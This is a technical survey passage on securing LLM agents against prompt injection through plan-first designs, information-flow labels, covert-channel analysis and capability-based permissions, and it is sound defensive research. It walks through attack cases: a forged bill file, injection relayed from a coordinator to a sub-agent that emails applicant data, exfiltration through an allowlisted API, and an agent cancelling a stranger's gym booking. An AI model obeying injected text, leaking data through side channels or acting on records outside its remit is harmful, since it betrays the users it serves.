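A plan written in advance can include branches, such as "if the invoice is over £1,000, ask the manager; otherwise pay it". The invoice determines which branch runs, but it cannot add a third option. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and do not count it as a security failure. Their definition of control-flow integrity requires only that the agent stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information.

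This definition is less reassuring when a plan can branch to many different actions. One AgentDojo task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs with CaMeL's policies turned off, the privileged model wrote a program that could call any of several tools depending on what the file said, and the attack succeeded. CaMeL's design assumes that planning before reading keeps the file from influencing the choice of actions. CaMeL did plan first in these runs, but the plan let the file's contents determine which tools to call.

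Some tasks require the agent to act on what it reads, and Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that can handle them. Its privileged model can specify in the plan that a particular untrusted value should be treated as trusted, which they call endorsement. The model must do this before the plan reads any real data, so an injection in that data cannot cause an endorsement. A reviewer can also find each endorsement in the plan. Randori tests and repairs its plans in a simulated environment before running them in the real one.

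With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the harmless banking runs, twice the rate of CaMeL with policies on. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file said to pay, and the attacker had replaced the file. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the agent also could not complete the task when the file was genuine. Randori cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one by its source, just as CaMeL could not with Bob's address.

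### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when a coordinating agent passes work to specialised agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off. The user asked the system to send a colleague on Slack a summary of some job applicants. One agent fetched the applicants' details from a database, and the coordinator had its quarantined model summarise them. The coordinator then put the summary into a written instruction for a third agent, which sent the message. The database contained an injection, which led the third agent to also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

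Every agent had followed its own plan. The failure came from CaMeL's assumption that a request from the user is trustworthy. The third agent's "user" was the coordinator, whose message contained untrusted text from the database, so the third agent received that text as part of a trusted instruction.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any hierarchy of agents where some tool returns untrusted text and an agent can use one result in its next call, there is some request for which untrusted text shapes an agent's plan. If the agent with that tool has another agent below it, it can put the text into an instruction for that agent. Otherwise, it can return the text to its parent, which can put the text into a new instruction for the same agent.

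The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries a written instruction, which the interpreter does not let depend on any tool's output. The other carries named, labelled values that the receiving agent's privileged model cannot see. For example, the coordinator would write "send the attached summary to Julie" in the first channel and put the summary in the second. A prepared statement in a database similarly keeps a query separate from the values supplied to it.

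They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. Averaged over five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% succeeded when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none succeeded with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% figure means the failure was rare in these tests, but it may not be rare when an attacker aims at it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though the researchers warn against taking this as evidence of general robustness. On the industrial tasks, the second channel lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

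### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's security depends on policies that somebody has to write and keep up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists as a limitation. The paper also warns that users may tire of approving actions and start agreeing to everything. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he struggled with such policies himself and was nervous about any design that left them to ordinary users.

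Tallam and Miller suggest dividing actions into three tiers by risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check. Changes within the user's own environment would need a quick confirmation if they involved untrusted values. Actions that are irreversible or visible to outsiders would keep the full checks and require strong approval from the user. For companies with hundreds of tools, they recommend replacing separate Python functions with a shared rule language, so that a rule such as "share only within the company" is defined in one place.

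These proposals are sensible, but Tallam and Miller do not report testing the tiers on an agent. They cite studies of other access-control systems in which a similar approach let over 90% of legitimate work continue, but that result may not carry over to agents. The tiers also would not help much with the hardest cases. Sending Bob his document belongs in the top tier, so the user would still face a prompt, stricter than before. The most likely benefit is fewer prompts for minor actions, which might leave users more attentive to important ones.

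### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL's policies are also limited because each checks only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles security alerts and must eventually resolve or escalate every ticket it opens. The agent breaks this rule by finishing without resolving or escalating a ticket, which no check on a single call can detect. CaMeL also detects a forbidden call only when the agent reaches it, by which point the agent may have done a lot of work.

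Their system, CaMeLoT, examines the whole plan before anything runs. It converts the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them. It marks each point with the tool called there and whether each argument comes from a trusted source. A program called a model checker then searches every path through the map for a violation. The rules are in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The rule about tickets, slightly shortened, is

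AG( open_ticket ⇒ AF( resolve ∨ escalate ) )

AG means "at every point on every path", AF means "at some point on every path from here", and ∨ means "or". If the plan breaks a rule, the model checker returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes that path to the privileged model and asks for a better plan. Plans that pass are still subject to CaMeL's own checks.

CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 trust policies that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo. The other six depend at least partly on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently open a shared file. In the security-alert scenario, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans that the researchers wrote, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the scenario's seven rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows what temporal rules add but not how often real agents would need them.

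Checking a plan early also means checking it with less information. Nikolaou and colleagues use a plan much like the one for Bob's document, in which the quarantined model finds Bob's address in some messages and the agent writes to him there. CaMeLoT rejects this plan under a rule that recipients must come from trusted sources. Because it decides before the quarantined model reads the messages, it would reject the plan even if they were genuine. A repaired plan might take the address from the user's contacts instead. If no trusted source had the address, the agent could not do the task under that rule.

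CaMeLoT can also derive some rules from the user's request, which reduces the work of writing them. A language model picks from a fixed set of requirements, such as "do A before B", and ordinary code turns its choices into formulas. On AgentDojo, the model identified exactly the right set of actions with side effects for 85 of the 97 tasks. These rules check that the plan does what the user asked, so they complement the security policies but cannot replace them. An error rate of about one in eight would also be too high for a rule that had to block attacks.

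### False content in a permitted action

None of these designs ensures that what the agent writes is true. In an example from *Design Patterns*, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan fixes the recipient, and the boss is allowed to see the schedule. But an injection in a calendar entry can still change the body of the email however the attacker likes, so the boss can receive a false schedule even though every check passes.

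The same could happen with Bob's document. If the altered notes keep Bob's real address but name a different file that he is allowed to read, the policy will still allow it to be sent. The readers label prevents a leak, but it does not record which file Bob asked for.

Restricting answers to a fixed list limits how much an attacker can communicate through them. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so an attacker who controls a choice among eight email categories controls at most three bits. The attacker can get an email misfiled but cannot write a sentence. This works for sorting and scoring but not for summaries, which are useful because their content isn't limited to a fixed list.

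Tallam and Miller propose that another program inspect everything the agent produces for suspicious links, embedded commands and contradictions with the task. They would also screen the user's request, since CaMeL trusts it completely, and label text from uploaded files so that it could not lead to an irreversible action without special permission. Labelling uploads fits CaMeL's design well, but the two screening steps rely on recognising bad text, so they have the weakness that CaMeL was meant to avoid. Tallam and Miller point out that language models detect contradictions with over 90% accuracy on a standard dataset, but the sentences in that dataset were not written to deceive a security check.

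### Signals outside the labels

CaMeL tracks the values that a program handles, but information can also leak through side channels, which are signals such as the number of requests the program makes, how long it runs and whether it stops with an error. If any of these depends on a secret, an outsider who observes it may learn part of the secret, even if every labelled value went only to people allowed to read it.

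CaMeL has a strict mode that reduces the problem, and Tallam and Miller propose switching it on automatically whenever a secret determines how often a loop repeats. In that mode, actions that change anything would need the user's approval or be blocked. Tallam and Miller also propose combining repeated requests into one, making successes and failures look the same from outside, and denying the program access to precise clocks. These remedies come from older work on secure hardware and cryptography, and the two have not measured how well the remedies work in an agent.

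Garby and colleagues found that the tracking also has gaps inside the interpreter. It labels the steps a program takes, but a skipped step can reveal information too. Another gap is that when a program fails, ordinary software outside the tracked interpreter tries again, and the failure may have depended on a secret. CaMeL censors error messages to limit this leak, but without a formal guarantee. A single retry reveals at most one bit, which most tracking systems tolerate, but repeated retries can reveal the whole secret.

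Randori avoids the retry problem by keeping the whole loop inside a language that tracks the flow of information. Garby and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no program in this language can leak secrets to public outputs, except through whether the program finishes. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put the right checks on the tools.

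## Tracking where information may flow

CaMeL's labels and the proof behind Randori both belong to information-flow control, a field that dates from the 1970s. Access control, the more familiar kind of protection, decides who may open a file but doesn't limit what a program does with the contents afterwards. The recruiting agent, for instance, needs permission to read applicants' details and to send email, but together these permissions let it send one applicant's details to another. A flow-control system labels the details when the agent reads them, passes the label on to anything the agent derives from them, and checks the label before the agent sends anything out.

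### The label lattice

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) supplied the mathematics for tracking information flow. Its model labels every file, variable and user with a security class. The notation A → B means that information in class A may flow to class B, and A ⊕ B is the class of any result that depends on one input from A and one from B.

Denning argued that any consistent set of such rules forms a lattice, in which some members rank above others and any two members have a join, the lowest member that ranks at or above both. She reasoned that a rule is pointless if a program can get round it in two steps. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, the rules must also let it flow from A to C. Likewise, rules that permit c := a + b must also permit c := a, because a program could set b to zero. The class of a result must therefore be at or above the class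 of every input, and the join is the lowest class that meets this condition. This means a system can check operations one at a time, since a series of permitted flows cannot add up to a forbidden one.

One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records, where each class is a set of these categories. Medical information may flow into a file labelled {medical, financial}, but the contents of that file may not flow into one labelled {medical}.

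*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents with a two-part label, much like CaMeL's sources and readers. The confidentiality part is the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two such sets is their intersection. If Ann, Bob and Carl may read one text, and Bob, Carl and Dina may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both. The integrity part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything with an untrusted input is untrusted. Moving up this lattice therefore means fewer readers and less trust.

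### A note, a calendar entry and a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to tell Bob when Thursday's meeting starts. The agent's context window already contains three texts:

- a private note, which is trusted and which only the user may read;
- a calendar entry, which is trusted and which the user and Bob may read;
- a web page, which is untrusted and which anyone may read.

Two policies from Costa and colleagues apply to the email tool. Under the trust rule, the decision to send must not depend on untrusted data. Under the readers rule, every recipient must be allowed to read the message's contents.

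The model writes "The meeting starts at three." That fact is in the calendar entry, which Bob may read. But the model computes every word from its whole context window, so its output takes the join of all three labels. The web page makes the output untrusted. The permitted readers are {user} ∩ {user, Bob} ∩ {everyone} = {user}. The email breaks both rules, so the system refuses to send it.

| What the model has read | Integrity | Readers | Email to Bob |
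|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar entry | Trusted | User, Bob | Sent |
| Calendar entry and web page | Untrusted | User, Bob | Refused by the trust rule |
| Calendar entry and note | Trusted | User | Refused by the readers rule |
| All three | Untrusted | User | Refused by both rules |

In an ordinary program, a line of code that copies the start time from the calendar entry reads only that entry, so the copy takes only that entry's label. But nobody has a reliable way to tell which part of a model's input a sentence came from, so the safe assumption is that it came from the whole input. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the result label explosion. Every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

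The problem gets worse as an agent works, because the context window keeps what the agent has read and the window's label can only move up. Some computers that handled classified files in the late 1960s had the same problem. They raised the classification of any file a user opened to the highest level then in use, so a dictionary consulted while writing a secret report became secret too.

### Hiding results from the planner

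Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent designed to keep the context window's label low. Like the two-model pattern, it can store tool results in variables and give the planning model only their names. But it hides a result only when showing it would raise that label. When a tool returns a list of emails, FIDES checks each field separately. The planner might receive the dates, which the mail system set, but only variable names in place of the subjects and bodies. It chooses one call at a time and can use any results it has been shown, whereas CaMeL's planner has to write the whole plan in advance.

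In the example with Bob, all three texts would be in variables. The planner could ask an isolated model to extract the start time from the calendar variable alone. The answer would take only the calendar entry's label, so the email would go out. FIDES also labels a tool call and its arguments separately. A policy can therefore require that the choice of recipient is trusted but allow untrusted text in the message body.

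Some tasks depend on what a variable contains. The planner can open the variable, which raises the label of its context window. FIDES can instead restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no or choosing an item from a fixed list, as in Willison's design. The label then records the answer's type as well as its source, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text. For example, the planner could check whether an email contains a meeting request and create the event without reading the email.

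Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, without the restricted answers. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is convenient for a test, but whoever deploys the system would have to work out which fields an outsider can write to. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
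|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Plain agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows that label spread reduces the number of tasks the plain agent completes. The plain agent avoids this loss only on the travel tasks, where the policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text. On the other tasks, hiding results recovers part of the loss. The average completion rate for FIDES was 8 percentage points higher than for the plain agent with policies, and 16 points higher when both used o1, a reasoning model from 2024. Switching to o1 raised FIDES from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, so much of the shortfall there came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables, and current models may do better still.

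As with CaMeL, a better model cannot fix every failure. In 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads. Many of the banking failures happened because the user had told the agent to follow a file's instructions and the policy correctly stopped it.

The researchers counted no successful attacks against either agent with policies on. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers discounted them because the benchmark had misjudged the outcome or the policies allowed the action. With policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES and 152 against the plain agent. Hiding results therefore stops most attacks by itself, but the planner can still read an untrusted variable, and only the policies limit what it does next.

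In one of the successes, a user asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the dates and amounts but hid the descriptions. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without opening any description. This broke no rule, since the planner had received only trusted values, but the labels did nothing to ensure that it had enough information to decide.

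### Flow rules inside a database

Flow rules can also apply before data reaches the model. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, propose enforcing them in the database, so that they cover every agent that uses it. A database can follow data much more precisely than a model can, because it knows which stored rows contributed to each row of an answer. Suppose a query matches row a₁ with rows b₁ and b₂ and then adds up the results. The origin of the total is

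a₁ × b₁ + a₁ × b₂

where × means that the query matched two rows and + means that it combined the results.

A rule in the FlowGuard language names a table, sets a condition on the contributing rows, and specifies what to do if the condition fails. One rule drops any line of a public report if fewer than three people contributed to that line. An access rule could not express this, because whether a line is safe to release depends on how the query combined the rows.

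The rule against prompt injection adds a mark called "sanitized" to every row, which starts as false for anything a user or an agent writes and becomes true once the row has passed some check. The database then leaves out any line of an answer that depends on a row still marked false. In the paper's example, a merchant puts a command to delete a table in the description of a tea. An agent that summarises the products would never receive that description.

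FlowGuard enforces a rule by rewriting each query to include the check. In early tests on standard database queries, this added almost no time to most queries and reduced enforcement overhead at least tenfold compared with methods that first record where every row came from. But the tests used a simple rule about the number of contributing rows and involved no agent or attack. The tracking also stops when an answer leaves the database for a model's context window. The rule against injection is only as reliable as the check used to assign the mark. Summers and colleagues suggest a person's review or a search for certain text patterns, but a pattern search would have the usual weakness of methods that try to recognise bad text.

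### Making exceptions

Marking a row as sanitised is a form of endorsement, which Randori's planner can also apply to an untrusted value. The equivalent for secrets is declassification, which releases selected information to people who could not otherwise read it. An agent needs endorsement when a user asks it to pay a bill that arrived by email, and declassification when the user asks it to tell Bob one fact from a private note.

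An exception is safe only if an attacker cannot cause it. Costa and colleagues show how their two rules interact. If a system keeps only the trust rule, an agent that has read the note and the calendar entry may email Bob about either. This counts as a deliberate release because nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision. Once the agent has also read the web page, the system refuses to send the email. If the system instead keeps only the readers rule, the web page could cause an email, but only to someone who was already allowed to read the email's contents.

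*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* holds that a policy must authorise every exception, and that only an authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer may set that policy. Text from outside can never widen it. The policy might require a person to approve each case, or take account of a digital signature on a manual. The paper warns that a signature shows who wrote the manual but not whether its instructions are safe. It also describes authorising exceptions securely as a longstanding problem.

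Randori gives this authority to the planning model, which is hard to reconcile with the view in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that the model is an untrusted component. Endorsing in advance protects the decision from outside text, but not from the model's own bad judgement. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing stops the planner from endorsing too freely. They suggest that the surrounding software could limit endorsement to answers from a small fixed set, or prevent endorsed code from producing further endorsements.

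They also criticise how FIDES can admit short answers. When a policy accepts an untrusted yes or no because of its type, a reviewer of the run cannot tell whether this was a harmless exception or a leak. Randori's endorsements are at least visible in the plan. The amount of information that can get through also grows with use, since twenty yes-or-no answers can carry twenty bits.

### Finer labels through a model

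More precise labels on a model's output would reduce the need for exceptions. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that finds the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. In the example with Bob, the second run would include only the calendar entry, so its output would need only that entry's label. The new responses are about as useful as the originals. One difficulty is that the choice of messages may itself depend on the ones left out.

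*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists three less developed ideas, all still research proposals. A label could record how much information an output contains about each input, instead of just applying or not applying. Researchers could also remove or change an input and measure how much the model's actions change. Or they could study the inside of the model closely enough to describe its computation as an algorithm, and track labels through that algorithm. The measurements would be estimates, and an attacker would have reason to look for a web page whose influence they miss.

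A system must also decide how much text each label covers. Individual tokens are too small to be useful, since a token doesn't show where a passage from one source ends. Message boundaries are a practical choice, and an agent that browses the web could label text by the site it came from.

### Noninterference

Checking labels before each tool call is a mechanism, and it needs a definition of what it is supposed to achieve. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced the standard one, called noninterference. One part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other sees afterwards, as SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, puts it. For a program P with public and secret inputs, this means

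public(x) = public(y) ⇒ public(P(x)) = public(P(y))

If two runs have the same public inputs, they must have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are. Replacing "public" with "trusted" gives the rule that untrusted text cannot change any trusted output, which is the goal of a defence against prompt injection.

Following copies of the data is not enough to achieve this. Denning gives the example

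if a = 0 then b := 0

If b was 1 beforehand, anyone who sees b afterwards learns whether a was zero, even though the program never copies a into b and doesn't change b when a is not zero. Denning calls this an implicit flow. Denning's contemporary Fenton proposed labeling the program's current position too, and raising that label inside any branch that depends on a secret. That works if each variable's label is fixed. CaMeL's labels change as the program runs, and CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a skipped step can reveal a secret.

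FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, a weaker property than full noninterference. It covers the data that goes into a tool call but does not try to stop implicit flows, which are what an observer might infer from which calls the agent makes. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance without mentioning it. Costa and colleagues accept this because full noninterference would, in effect, forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read a secret. The compromise seems reasonable for stopping prompt injection, since an attacker usually wants the document itself or a payment.

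### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Garby and colleagues wanted the full property. Randori runs in their LLMbda calculus, a small programming language first published in February 2026. Its basic operations include sending a prompt and running code that a model has written. The conversation with the model has a label, which rises as the program adds messages. A program can copy the conversation, add untrusted text to the copy and then discard the copy, so the main conversation keeps its label. To prevent implicit flows, the language doesn't allow a branch that depends on a secret to add anything to a public conversation.

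A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem has to be about probabilities. Take two starting states that look the same to some observer, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of the outcomes that the observer can see. If every run finishes, the theorem says that μ and ν are equal. Some runs may not finish, for instance because a policy stops them, and the two may then differ slightly. The limit is

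Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ (d₁ + d₂)

where Δ measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and d₁ and d₂ are the chances that a run doesn't finish. If 2% of runs stop early from one state and 4% from the other, the distance is at most 0.03.

Another theorem shows that secrets cannot reach public outputs even if an attacker chooses every untrusted input and the plan endorses all of them. Endorsing a forged bill can therefore cause a wrong payment, but it cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

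These theorems apply to every program in the language, including code the model writes during a run, whereas the guarantee for FIDES covers one fixed agent loop and treats the model as deterministic. The proofs also apply to the interpreter that calls the model. The main gap is that the calculus treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. Garby and colleagues list a better account of real outside services as future work.

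### Confinement and covert channels

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The customer can stop the program from opening other files, but also wants to be sure it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner. A customer who gets wrong answers has evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Anyone who gives an AI agent confidential documents has the same problem.

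Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds. Storage channels are files and other stored data that the program can write and its owner can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the service, are meant to carry some information to the owner, but the program can hide more in them. Covert channels were never meant for communication. For instance, one program can slow the computer down, and another can detect the slowdown. The signal may be faint and noisy, but with suitable coding it can carry data reliably, if slowly.

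Complete isolation would prevent all of this, but Lampson considered it impractical, since even harmless-looking requests to the operating system can leak information. He instead required that any program the confined one calls be either trustworthy or confined as well. For an agent, this includes every service it shares with others. In the incident at OpenAI, shared storage became a channel between agents that were supposed to be isolated. Lampson also proposed that the customer determine in advance what the remaining channels show, for example by fixing the amount of the bill. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

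Some of Lampson's remedies slow a system far more than others. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels carries an "unreasonable performance penalty". Covert channels are also hard to treat as bugs because, according to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, they are typically a side effect of trusted software working properly. Denning left them out of her model, and Costa and colleagues leave timing and the length of network messages out of theirs.

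Agents have many such channels. Costa and colleagues point out that even a web search may have effects visible to outsiders, for example in a site's visitor statistics. An agent that can only fetch pages from a single site still chooses which page to request and when. How much this matters depends on the secret's size. At one bit per request, copying a large customer database would take an impractical number of requests, but a 128-bit encryption key would take only 128.

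## Permissions and capabilities for agents

Flow control does not determine which permissions an agent has, and agents often hold and use more than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of eleven agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time.

### The access matrix

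The table of permissions that Anderson's reference monitor consults is called an access matrix. Butler Lampson set out its standard form in 1971. A small matrix for the recruiting agent might look like this.

| | Applications folder | Payroll file | Recruiter's email account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Read, write | None | Read, send |
| Recruiting agent | Read | None | Send |
| Payroll clerk | None | Read, write | None |

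A real access matrix is huge and mostly empty, so systems store it by column or by row. A column, kept with the resource, is an access list. The payroll file's list contains only the clerk, and when a program tries to open the file, the system checks the list for the user the program is running for. A row, kept with the running program, is a list of capabilities. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966, and CaMeL later used it for labels. A capability identifies a resource and authorises its use. A program cannot invent one, because the operating system keeps the real capabilities in protected memory and gives the program only numbers that refer to them.

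Access lists and capabilities record the same permissions but make different tasks easy. With access lists, a file's owner can see who may open it and remove a name, but finding everything one agent may do means searching every list. With capabilities, a reviewer can read an agent's permissions in one place, but revoking everyone's access to a file may mean tracking down many copies of the capability. Programs can also pass capabilities to each other, so the capabilities a program holds show only what it can do directly.

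### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

On most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the user who started it. Security engineers call this ambient authority, because the permissions apply to every request without the program having to choose which permission to use. An agent running under an employee's login can open any file that the employee can.

Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes how this can go wrong. A compiler on a commercial time-sharing system had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

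*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to confusing the authority to act with the choice of what to act on. A file name identifies a file but carries no permission, so the compiler had to use its own permission. If the user had needed to supply a capability for the output file, the attempt would have failed because the user had none for the billing file.

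An agent's tools correspond to the compiler's permissions. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools a model can see as its standing authority, and argues that high-risk tools should be available only when the task requires them and someone has authorised their use.

Capabilities do not fully solve the confused deputy problem for agents. In Hardy's example, the user had to name a file, so the system could have required the user's capability for it. A job applicant supplies only the text of a CV, and an agent that follows instructions in that text uses capabilities the recruiter gave it for the real task. Still, if those capabilities cover only the applications folder, the agent cannot open the payroll file, whatever instructions a CV contains.

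### Capsicum and seL4

Capsicum, which Robert Watson and colleagues introduced in 2010, adds capabilities to the FreeBSD operating system. A program first opens the files and connections it needs, then makes a system call to enter capability mode. From then on, it cannot open a file by its full path or connect to a network address of its choice. It can use only what it already holds or receives from another program, and each item has its own list of permitted operations, such as reading but not writing. The program cannot leave this mode, and neither can any process it starts. For example, a program that converts untrusted documents could open one document and an output file, then enter capability mode before reading the document. An attacker who took control of the program through the document would get access to those two files and little else.

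seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It applies the same rule to everything. A program needs a capability to send a message, use a device or obtain more memory. In 2009 its developers published a machine-checked proof that the kernel's code, about 8,700 lines of C, matches its specification. Later proofs showed that the specification stops programs from exceeding the authority their capabilities give them. This comes close to the complete analysis that Anderson wanted. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, and they leave out timing channels. They also cannot show that whoever set up the system gave each program the right capabilities.

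Both systems suit programs whose needs are known before they start. An agent's task may change as it works, so a component outside the agent has to decide whether to grant it more access.

### Tokens that expire and narrow

Agents do much of their work through online services, where the nearest thing to a capability is a token, a string of characters sent with each request. Under OAuth, the most common standard, a user approves access once and the service issues a token with a "scope", such as permission to read contacts. OAuth tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. A short lifetime and a narrow scope limit what a thief can do with one.

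Keeping valuable credentials away from the agent is safer still. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The user's credentials stay in the computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine, so the code cannot leak them. The virtual machine gets a single-session token with reduced permissions, which can be cancelled without affecting the user's credentials.

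When an agent hands part of a job to another agent, it should be able to pass on some of its authority but never more than it has. Engineers call this attenuation. One way is to ask a central server for a narrower token each time, which adds a round of communication. *CAPMAS* (2026) instead uses macaroons, a kind of token that the holder can narrow without contacting anyone. Suppose a service with a secret key k issues a token for the applications folder. The signatures work like this:

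s₀ = H(k, "token 17")

s₁ = H(s₀, "applications folder only")

s₂ = H(s₁, "read only")

H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The service gives a coordinating agent the first two pieces of text and s₁. The coordinator adds "read only", computes s₂, and passes the text and s₂, but not s₁, to a second agent. When the second agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from k and compares the result with s₂. The second agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove "read only" because that would require s₁, which it cannot work out from s₂.

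*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same rule to an initial grant that covers files, operations, the purpose of the work, the labels of the data, where data may go, and how many times agents may delegate further. Each agent can narrow any of these for the next one but cannot widen them, and revoking an agent's permissions also revokes those passed down from it.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues short-lived tokens and checks every tool call without using a language model. Each token is tied to one agent's identity, so another agent can't use a stolen copy. In tests, the broker blocked four attacks that succeeded in the default setup: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent. These tests show that the broker works as designed, but they give only one result per threat and don't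 measure how well it would resist an attacker who studied it for weaknesses.

A token records who passed authority to whom, but not why the agent made a particular request. A sub-agent may hold a valid token to send email, for instance, but request to send a message only because of a sentence in a CV. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that each decision needs two records, one tracing the authority back to a person and the other tracing the content that led to the request. Flow labels provide the second record.

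### When an allowlist grants too much

Claude Cowork can send network traffic only to addresses on an allowlist, which must include Anthropic's own API because the product cannot work without it. The design treated any request to a listed address as permitted, even though other Anthropic customers use the same API address and the key sent with a request determines whose account it acts on. An outside researcher reported that text in a user's file could lead Claude to send the user's other files to someone else's account, which the sandbox allowed because the address was on the list.

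Anthropic's account of May 2026 concludes that an allowlist entry is better understood as a capability grant than as a destination filter, because permitting an address permits every function available there, for any account the service recognises. As a remedy, a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry the token issued to that session, so a request with anyone else's key fails. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

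The original check covered the name of a resource but not the authority that came with the request. The new check requires the two to match, as they do by definition in a capability. The same problem could arise with any permitted service that holds accounts for many people, such as a file-sharing site. The fix is harder to apply there because the agent's developer may not control how the service issues tokens.

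An agent with the right account may still act on something it should leave alone. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) distinguishes between being able to reach an endpoint (a function that a service offers) and being entitled to act on a particular record there. In an Australian case from August 2026, an agent booking a gym class cancelled a stranger's reservation. It had legitimate access to the booking system, which was built on the assumption that anyone able to call the cancellation function would cancel only their own bookings. A sandbox would not have helped, because the agent never left the area where it was supposed to work.

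CoSAI recommends that authorisation cover the requester, the action, the resource affected and the conditions. If a service cannot express a restriction an agent is supposed to have, the agent's request should fail. In the gym case, the missing check belonged in the booking system, which the agent's owner could not change, but the owner could still have limited what the agent could put in its requests.

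### Rules on arguments

A rule that permits the email tool by name alone lets the agent email anyone, so useful rules have to cover a tool's arguments as well as its name. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system with such rules, one of which might allow Slack messages only when the recipient is "alice". Before each tool call, ordinary code applies the rules that forbid calls and then those that allow them. It blocks any call that matches no rule and tells the agent why, so the agent can try something else.

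Progent uses a language model to write a policy for each task and update it as the agent works. In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list requires summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to Alice's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing tools to read email and post messages. After the agent looks up the account name, the model proposes restricting messages to that account.

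Some updates add permissions and others remove them, and Progent treats the two differently. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. To check this, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P does not. If one exists, the update needs approval. Suppose one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model that writes the policy falls for it. The solver finds that the new policy would allow an email to the stranger, and the update waits for approval.

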